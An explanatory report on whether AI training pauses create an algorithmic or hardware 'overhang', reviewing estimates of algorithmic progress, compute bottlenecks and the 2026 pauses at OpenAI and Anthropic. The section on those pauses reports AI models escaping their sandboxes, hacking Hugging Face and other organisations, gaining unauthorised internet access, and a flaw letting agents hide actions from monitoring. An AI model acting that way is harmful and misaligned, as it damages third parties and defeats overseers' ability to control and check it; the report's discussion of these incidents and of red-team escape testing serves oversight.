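# Algorithmic research during an AI training pause and the overhang it creates

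## What is the overhang objection to a training pause?

A training pause is a temporary halt, voluntary or legally required, to training AI models above some size or capability. Its advocates want time for safety research and for governments to prepare. The overhang objection is that such a pause would make AI development more dangerous. Researchers would keep improving algorithms and engineers would keep improving chips during the pause. When it ended, developers could put all of those improvements into a new model at once, so progress would come in one large jump instead of gradually.

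Whether this is right depends on which inputs to an AI model a pause stops and which it leaves alone.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote. The model is a network of connected nodes, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers, which takes less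 computation but a lot of labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A big training run comes at the end of a long search for methods that work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computation in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23 and 12 percent of this spending, respectively. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificially generated training data, basic research and unreleased models.

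Three companies are a small sample, and the error bars are wide. The figures also measure dollars rather than calculations, and experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final runs' share of the calculations is probably higher than their share of the money. Some of the unreleased models may have been large enough for a cap to restrict them. Even so, a rule that stopped only the largest runs would probably leave most of a developer's research computing available.

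### Effective compute and the two kinds of overhang

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computer performs. Two runs of equal size can produce models of very different quality if one uses better methods. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less computation. Hardware progress increases the computation available, through better, cheaper or more chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that better algorithms and cheaper computation both reduce the hardware a developer needs for a given capability.

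Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer who uses ten times as many FLOP, with methods that need a third as many FLOP for the same result, has raised effective compute thirtyfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that over ten years physical computation grew by a factor of ten million and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of more than ten thousand. In the paper's own experiments, some improvements saved proportionally more computation in larger runs, so no single efficiency figure holds at every scale.

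An overhang is the gap between the capability developers have and what they could quickly reach if restrictions were lifted. Suppose that during a pause the total capacity of the chips available to a developer doubles, and researchers find methods that halve the computation needed. The developer could then train with four times the old effective compute. The doubling from better or more plentiful chips is hardware overhang, and the doubling from methods found during the pause but not yet used at full scale is algorithmic overhang.

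### The 2023 letter and its critics

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how to verify compliance.

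The request was narrow: the signatories wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and they wanted labs to redirect research towards making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. A lab could have complied in full while training models up to the level of GPT-4, testing new designs at small scale, working on theory and buying chips. The signatories asked for oversight and tracking of large pools of computing capacity, but they did not ask anyone to stop designing or making chips.

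In an online debate later in 2023, among people who mostly took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire, and hardware overhang was one of her main reasons. She observed that most pause proposals covered only software. She thought chip development would be much harder to stop politically, because consumer electronics and science depend on the same processors. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy sixteen times as much computation at the end of a ten-year pause.

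Jeffrey Heninger illustrated the worry with a thought experiment in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published that December by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He imagined a worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities that lasts five years and is then completely lifted. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could immediately train with far more computation once it ended, and a period of extremely rapid growth would follow. Because the ban also stops algorithmic progress, the overhang in this example comes entirely from hardware.

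In his summary of the 2023 debate, the blogger Scott Alexander considered both algorithmic and hardware progress. He wrote that a pause might slow algorithmic progress very slightly, since researchers would have fewer large models on which to test their ideas, and would not slow hardware progress at all. Critics who focus on algorithms argue that a cap on the largest models leaves nearly all research legal, and that companies already earning money from AI have a strong incentive to keep paying for it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. Even at the low end, a year of research would be worth as much as tripling the number of chips.

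Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses these numbers to raise a related but separate concern about the period while restrictions are still in force. As methods improve, a dangerous model may come to need less computation than the legal limit, or so little that someone could train it on a small cluster that no inspector watches. The overhang objection is about a jump in AI capabilities after the pause ends.

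### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. A pause caps large training runs and little else.
2. Theory, small experiments and chip development go on.
3. Outsiders cannot monitor this work well enough to stop it.
4. The gains from it accumulate, because nobody can use them at full scale.
5. When the pause ends, developers use the accumulated gains all at once.
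6. An abrupt jump in capability is more dangerous than steady growth to the same level.

The critics conclude that a pause leaves the world worse off than no pause. Their premises rest on different kinds of evidence, and one can be false while the others hold, though people often accept or reject the argument as a single claim. Zach Stein-Perlman made this point in 2023 in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. He wrote that a cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later if and only if someone suddenly reverses or evades the policy and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been without it. He called the blanket claim that slowing AI creates an overhang "far too strong".

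Premise 1 holds for the 2023 letter but not for stricter proposals. The regime that Barnett analyses, for example, would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, track the production of AI chips and restrict research that raises general AI capabilities. A cap can also fail by not stopping any training runs. According to Alexander, most people in the debate expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next large run anyway. If so, a six-month pause would have created almost no overhang and barely delayed AI development.

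It is hard to dispute that some work would continue under a cap on large runs (premise 2), but its speed is less certain. Stein-Perlman lists several ways AI progress leads to more progress: stronger models help researchers work faster, bring in revenue, and attract investment and talent. A pause weakens all of these. But it might also shift staff and money from large runs to algorithms, which would strengthen the objection, though he doubts that labs can switch between the two so easily.

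The critics need premise 3, the claim about monitoring, to answer the obvious reply that a pause could forbid algorithmic research too. They do not need it against the 2023 letter, which would have left that research legal. Research is harder to monitor than chip production, because a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, while a new training method may need only a few people and a modest cluster. Barnett expects that restraint lasting more than a few months would require some limits on research, and he concedes that enforcing and verifying them may be hard. A government that cannot monitor the research also cannot tell how large the overhang has become when it decides whether to end the pause.

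Premise 4, that the gains accumulate, may be only partly true. Stein-Perlman contrasts two simplified pictures. In one, a lab that stops for two years returns to an underlying curve of possible progress once it may train again. This is called catch-up, meaning faster progress after a pause that brings capabilities back towards the trend they would have followed without the pause. In the other, the lab resumes at its old rate and stays two years behind. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where. One reason to doubt full catch-up is that labs learn from each large run how to do the next. He suggests that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a lab that had done one of 10^27 the year before.

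The size of the overhang also depends on whether the cap limits capability or compute. The 2023 letter proposed a limit on how powerful a model could be. Under a rule like that, developers can't use a better algorithm to make a stronger model until the pause ends. If the law instead limits FLOP, they can use each new method immediately in models of the permitted size. Capabilities then rise during the pause, which is the leak that worries Barnett, but the jump at the end is smaller.

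Premise 5 is about politics as much as technology. A government could raise the cap in stages, but Belrose doubted that any government would manage an orderly phase-out, and thought that even an orderly one would let the hardware available for training grow faster than it would have without a pause. Pauses can also end by accident, and Stein-Perlman mentions expiry dates, court rulings and alarm at a foreign rival's progress as possible causes. If a pause holds and nobody evades it, though, the overhang never leads to a jump in capabilities.

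Developers with spare chips after a pause need not use them to speed up capability research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab whose computing capacity quadruples every year and whose research speed doubles when its research computing quadruples. If that lab stops capability research for a year and then resumes with its usual share of chips, the model's equations imply that it advances twice as fast as it would have from the same starting point a year earlier. This is a marked acceleration but well short of an instant leap. The lab could also follow its original schedule, a year late, with one eighth of its computing capacity instead of one half, and give the difference to safety research. A regulator able to enforce that choice could direct the hardware overhang toward safety. Gan's model assumes no algorithmic progress during the halt, so it doesn't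 cover algorithmic overhang.

Belrose's case relied most on premise 6. She attributed almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability that is too quick for people to correct mistakes on the way. Gan counts the risk differently. Part of it builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, and part comes with each advance to a stronger model and depends on how far developers go, not how fast. On this account, speed is harmful when safety knowledge fails to keep up, and a pause is meant to give people time to build that knowledge. Someone could therefore accept all six premises and still favour a pause because they think the safety work done during it would outweigh the danger of the jump in capability after it. Belrose thought it would not, partly because safety researchers would spend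 the pause testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4.

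## What did the pauses of 2026 stop, and what went on?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, halted or postponed some of their own training. No law required them to, and no agreement obliged their rivals to do the same. Their choices are useful evidence on whether a pause caps large runs and whether most research goes on regardless, the first two premises of the overhang objection. They offer much less evidence on what happens when a pause ends.

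Most of these halts concerned reinforcement learning (RL), the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. In many tasks the model writes and runs code or uses other software tools, while developers try to confine it to a sealed environment. That summer the confinement failed during tests at both companies. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had hacked three organisations.

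### OpenAI in August and September

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Meanwhile, the company was doing "smaller-scale training and evaluations" to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

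The restrictions also affected everyday research. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or reach the internet. It later opened a narrower, more secure route and assessed each job before letting it restart. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra, its next flagship model, were still waiting to move to better protected systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work in the move. Help Net Security reported significant costs and delays to frontier research.

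OpenAI was worried about what a capable model might do with tools, and small experiments can be dangerous in that way too. So some of the small-scale research that would add to an algorithmic overhang stopped along with the large run. This differs somewhat from the pause that critics have in mind, in which small experiments continue freely.

The September pause was broader and shorter. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error that month and gained limited internet access. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), quoted the company as also halting "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", where inference means running a trained model. The halt did not cover less capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model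 training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, RL training and internal inference of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments, and it fixed the flaws they found.

Stopping tool-using inference probably slows research more than it would have a few years ago, because AI agents now do part of the work. The best evidence comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was responsible for most of the speed-up. If OpenAI relies on its models to a similar degree, its September pause reduced its research labour as well as stopping training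 runs.

Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI for nearly all of this information. OpenAI announced the two-week RL pause after it ended, and disclosed the October restart on 23 October, three weeks late. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had some access to the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Their findings covered how well OpenAI could monitor its agents, not whether a training pause held.

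### Anthropic in August

Anthropic's first pause was narrower. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic wrote that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. Nolan (2026) reported the pause on 2 September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause covered only particular kinds of task, so pre-training and RL on other tasks could continue.

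The company also decided which environments counted as higher-risk. METR's researchers were inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, which overlaps with this period, but they were there to study how fast AI was speeding up research.

### Anthropic's delay of its next flagship model

The pause closest to the one in the overhang objection is the delay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve AI capabilities more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he set out possible legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. He presented these measures as a way to slow AI development, and still considered stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

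Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

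Anthropic did not pause its smaller internal research and development, according to a footnote by Amodei quoted in Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Amodei wrote that this "will allow us to make up some (but far from all) of the delay". UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports the same footnote. Neither article gives a figure for how much of the delay could be made up.

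The footnote is the most direct statement a developer has made on this dispute. Amodei concedes the critics' second premise, that research continues, and part of the fourth, that its gains accumulate for later use. But he expects those gains to offset only part of what the company loses. His forecast falls between the full catch-up and the lasting lag that Stein-Perlman described, closer to the lag. If research recovered two of the six weeks, for example, the company would end up four weeks behind its original schedule.

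The forecaster's interests could bias his forecast in either direction. He was asking Congress to slow the whole industry, so he had reason to stress how much his own company was giving up. But his company had listed on the stock market 11 days earlier, which gave him reason to assure shareholders that it could recover some of the loss.

Research could shorten the delay in two ways. A run that starts in January can use methods that researchers found in November and December. Chips that would have been busy with pre-training can also run experiments in the meantime, if Anthropic chooses to use them like that. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that gives a rough sense of what extra chips are worth:

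speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

By this formula, a lab that doubled its computing for experiments and kept the same staff would work about 37 percent faster, gaining a little more than two weeks of extra progress over six weeks. A pause would probably free too little computing for that, since final training runs use less than half of a developer's research computing.

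Anthropic is also moving staff off capabilities work. In the months before the essay, it moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its RL, pre-training and inference teams, to alignment, security and safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. By Tadepalli's formula, losing a tenth of its research labour would slow a lab by about 6 percent. The worry that a pause shifts talent from large runs to algorithms does not fit this case well, because much of the talent is going to safety.

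Two further measures restrict how the remaining research feeds into new models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses the safety of significant algorithmic advances, and how easily people can monitor the resulting models, before it uses the advances in training. A method that fails this assessment is left out of the next run, even if it would have saved a lot of computation. Anthropic also waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait.

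Customers will notice little effect from the pauses. Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, and some launches were late. It still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

### Could anyone check Anthropic's delay?

Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. Outsiders had not seen the original November date and will not see when pre-training begins. Anthropic alone also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to proceed.

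The same critic, Tech Trenches, accepts that there was some delay. Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before its stock market listing, that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new frontier model "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what the company's chips and researchers have been doing since.

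A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one set of models and be about to spend several weeks post-training them anyway. The pause would then barely delay its work. Another commenter replied that after such a public promise, someone inside the company would probably expose a sham. Scott Alexander reported a similar doubt about the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

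Anthropic has begun to host embedded evaluators, independent experts who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. They are the obvious people to confirm a start date or examine how the company is using its chips. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the AI companies are not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. METR had a similar problem. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An outsider would need the details of unreleased algorithms to estimate an algorithmic overhang, and a company has good commercial reasons to keep those details secret.

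### Why these pauses are weak evidence about a jump

What followed OpenAI's two pauses is weak evidence about whether pauses create an overhang. A supporter of pauses might point out that no sudden leap followed. A critic might answer that OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as AFP reported, just after the August pause.

OpenAI released Astra six days after restarting its largest RL run, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* described as the run that would produce Astra. But OpenAI had already announced Astra on 2 August, along with ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal version, according to 凤凰网's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026). A capable Astra therefore existed before the run restarted, and six days gave a very large run little time to change it substantially. Anthropic released Claude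 Opus 5.5 three weeks after its post about the August pause. Pre-training alone takes weeks or months, so most of the work on that model probably came earlier. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cannot contain anything from a pre-training run that has not started.

The pauses were also too short for much algorithmic progress to accumulate. At the rates Barnett cites, a factor of 3 to 60 per year, 11 days of research at full speed would be equivalent to 3 to 13 percent more computation, and six weeks to 13 to 60 percent more. OpenAI's research did not run at full speed in September, and Anthropic has moved staff away from capabilities, so the true gains are probably smaller. Successive models also differ in size, data and post-training, so an outsider would struggle to detect an algorithmic effect of a few percent.

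A company that pauses alone cannot produce the jump that critics fear, because its rivals keep training. Even if it catches up completely, it only reaches the level they have already reached. Constantin notes that on the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. The overhang objection applies to a pause that holds back all the leading developers, so that nobody has used the accumulated methods at full scale when the pause ends.

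Anthropic's delay was still in force in early December. Its next flagship will be a better test than Astra because it will come from a pre-training run that the company says it held back. Measuring the catch-up would require knowing how good the model would have been if training had started in November. Extending the old trend would not show this, because progress at Anthropic was already speeding up before the delay, by a factor that METR put between 1.3 and 3. That acceleration alone could produce an unusually strong model in 2027.

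## How much can algorithms improve without large training runs?

The size of an algorithmic overhang depends on how fast methods improve during a pause. Existing estimates of the rate of improvement come from years in which training runs were growing quickly. With training runs capped, progress could be slower because some methods are hard to find or exploit at small scale. It could also be faster if a pause moved chips and people from large runs into research.

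### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers infer algorithmic progress by comparing models, because they cannot observe it directly. If a newer model performs as well as an older one but took a third of the FLOP to train, methods have become three times as efficient. Most estimates count better training data as part of this gain.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes two ways to turn such comparisons into a yearly rate. One is to pick a level of capability, find the model that reached it with the fewest FLOP at each date, and measure how fast that number falls. The other is to fit an equation to many models at once, which Ho and several colleagues did in a 2024 paper on language models released between 2012 and 2023. In their equation, a model predicts text better as it gets larger and trains on more data, and better methods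 act as a multiplier on both that grows at a steady rate. They found that the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 per year.

That equation assumes all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a researcher now at METR, argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Many estimates are still close to the original. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply a factor of about 3 or 4 per year, one of them a guess by Amodei. But including error bars, the pre-training estimates Ho collected range from 1.1 to 300.

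Ho's best guess is that the whole training process, including post-training, becomes about 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He finds even this estimate suspicious. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods would have to be about a million times as efficient, and the two models do not look different enough to explain such a gain.

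The highest figure in common use comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher measured how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model's capability falls. (He calls this catch-up, but it differs from catching up after a pause.) For each level of an index that averages ten benchmarks, he drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The median line fell 16-fold per year. An average weighted by his own judgement gave 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

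Each of these lines is based on eight models or fewer, and individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold per year. A commenter objected that two models known for wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the results. Scher removed them and got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the commenter conceded the point. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold improvement over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

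Matching a known capability takes less computation over time, partly for reasons that do not help anyone go beyond it. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). If a pause applies to everyone, no new, stronger model appears to copy. The overhang depends on how much stronger a new frontier model would be, for the same computation, because of methods found during the pause. The range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites in *The Closing Window* mixes this gain with the savings in matching known capabilities, and its lower part is probably the better guide to the overhang.

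### What past innovations cost to develop

Researchers need computation to test their ideas, so a cap on it might slow them down. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much they have needed so far. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had published unusually full details. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP of all the experiments in the original paper and worked out the speed of the chips. The table gives some examples. One H100 equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

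| Innovation | Year | FLOP used in experiments | Hardware in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the network design behind current language models | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips | 2019 | negligible | 50 |
| PTD-P, which splits the training of one model across thousands of chips | 2021 | negligible | 480 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the Transformer's main calculations | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
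| FP8-LM, which trains models with less precise numbers | 2023 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 16 |
| DeepSeekMoE, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | not reported |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a cap. Limiting total operations to the level of GPT-2's training run, around 10^21 FLOP, would still have allowed about half, as would limiting a researcher to eight H100 chips. He concluded that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

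The limits on FLOP and on hardware block different innovations. A quarter of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP because they were new ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Several of these still needed dozens or hundreds of H100 equivalents because they concern how to divide work among many chips. Together, the two limits would have blocked about two-thirds of the list.

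Few pause proposals are nearly that strict. The innovation on the list that needed the most compute took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a 2025 model. A cap near the size of the largest 2025 runs would have blocked none of the experiments that Barnett counted. This may change, since the compute used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold per year. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation that involved real training would take 10^24 FLOP, which is still 10 to 100 times less than a frontier model took in 2025.

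These figures leave out much of the computing the research used. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so he missed failed ideas, preliminary work and later tests at larger scale. He also had no data on the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he did not cover post-training. On the other hand, most of these researchers had plenty of computing and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

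A count of innovations also treats them all as equally valuable, when a few of them may be responsible for most of the progress.

### Methods that pay off mainly at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, provides the main evidence that a few innovations matter most. Ho's 2024 paper implied that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the newer components of a small modern Transformer with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the newer components saved less than half the computation. All the tested changes together, including the move to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the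 improvements partly overlap.

They found a much larger effect when they varied the size of the runs. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated this trend to about 10^22 FLOP, the typical run of a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain came from the Transformer and from a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

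If they are right, some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from training runs getting larger. A developer who discovered nothing new, but trained Transformers with about four times as much computation every year, would show an efficiency gain over LSTMs of the same size that grew by 63 percent per year, and no gain over earlier Transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the same error, in which people credit new algorithms with an improvement that an old one delivers as computation grows. Under a cap, this kind of progress would stop. It would resume when runs grew again, but because developers had more chips.

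Scale may also matter for finding new methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers, as observing that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Researchers have to run larger experiments to tell which ones are promising. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could also look useless in a small experiment and be excellent in a large one. They expect limits on computing, including legal ones, to slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

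The Transformer is a partial counterexample, because its inventors needed only 4 × 10^19 FLOP and eight chips to develop it, even though its benefits grew enormously with scale. A cap on training runs would have allowed that work, but most of its value would have stayed hidden until someone could train a larger model.

This is how scale-dependent methods could make an overhang worse. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a deliberately extreme formula that shows the effect:

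capability = min(A, T) × T

In this formula, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. Suppose a cap holds T at 100. Improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but improving it further has no effect. If researchers have raised A to 400 by the time the cap ends and T rises to 400, capability increases 16-fold, compared with fourfold if A had stayed at 100. So a cap can look effective while unused improvements accumulate. The formula doesn't account for whether researchers would look for methods they could not yet use, or could recognise them if they found them.

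The evidence for scale-dependence is only suggestive. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, so their conclusions about frontier models depend on extrapolating across several orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI's Ho calls heroic. They also could not test most improvements in data and did not cover recent advances in reinforcement learning.

There is also some evidence of fast progress at a fixed, small scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold per year, not far below the standard estimate of 3. However, people had access to much larger runs throughout those years and may have learned from them, so progress might not continue at this pace if large runs stopped.

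Capabilities improved during the year before Ho wrote, although training computation had not grown much. Methods that only help in larger runs can't easily explain this, and Ho thinks better data is part of the explanation. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate more of it artificially and spend billions of dollars on data and training tasks. Distillation can also save a lot of computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of the computation. Most of this work could continue during a pause, but developers could not distil from any model stronger than the best one that existed when the pause began.

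### Does a shortage of computing limit research?

Researchers also disagree about how much progress a lab could make by adding more or better researchers, human or AI, without more compute for experiments. Good researchers can choose better ideas and design experiments more carefully. But if every idea eventually needs a test that takes a lot of compute, extra researchers will have to wait for chips.

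Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing and researchers' labour can replace each other, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. The more strongly the companies shifted their spending towards computing in response, the better substitutes the two must be. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when labour and computing are good substitutes and 0 when adding more of one is no use without more of the other.

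Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, they counted the raw amount of computation available for research, and the elasticity was 2.58. In the second, they counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its frontier models. Those models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive, even though computing got cheaper. The elasticity in this version was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0.

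The elasticity greatly affects how much a lab gains from extra research labour. A lab might use AI to multiply its research labour by ten while its experimental computing stays the same. If the two inputs are weighted as in Tadepalli's formula from the last section, an elasticity of 2.58 gives about five times as much effective research. An elasticity of 1, which Tadepalli's formula assumes, gives about three and a half times as much, and an elasticity of 0 gives no increase.

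The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing for research as for training. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing went to final training runs, a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite. This suggests that experiments are a much larger share than Whitfill and Wu assumed, though the two estimates divide research from training differently. Whitfill and Wu warn that an error in this assumption would undermine the second version most.

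More recent work has not resolved the dispute. Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research, reviewed the arguments in a 2025 post. In June 2026 Scher still described the extent of the bottleneck as "not publicly established", and in September Cunningham and colleagues called Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a new model of AI-driven research that leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which the paper acknowledges could be a bottleneck.

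A pause on training alone could make near-frontier experiments easier to run. If those experiments are what researchers lack, a shortage of computing may not hold research back as supporters of a pause might hope. The cap freezes the size of the largest models while the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing, recently by about 3.3 times per year. Labs could therefore run more and more experiments at the permitted size, which would help them find methods that work at that size. The experiments would not help much with methods for the far larger runs labs hope to do after the pause, because nobody could test those methods at the intended scale.

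During a pause, algorithmic progress depends on how well researchers can predict the results of large runs from small ones. Whitfill and Wu include such predictions in their model but assume that people do not get better at them over time. A long pause would give labs a strong reason to get better at them.

### Chips freed from large runs

Some features of a pause could speed up algorithmic research rather than slow it. The simplest is that chips reserved for the next large training run would become available for experiments.

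The likely gain is small because final runs use so little of the total research computing. If OpenAI moved the tenth it spends on final runs to other research, that research would have 11 percent more computing and, by Tadepalli's formula, go about 5 percent faster. At MiniMax, where final runs took more than twice that share, the speed-up would be about 12 percent. Even if computing were the only constraint on research, the gains would be at most 11 percent at OpenAI and 30 percent at MiniMax.

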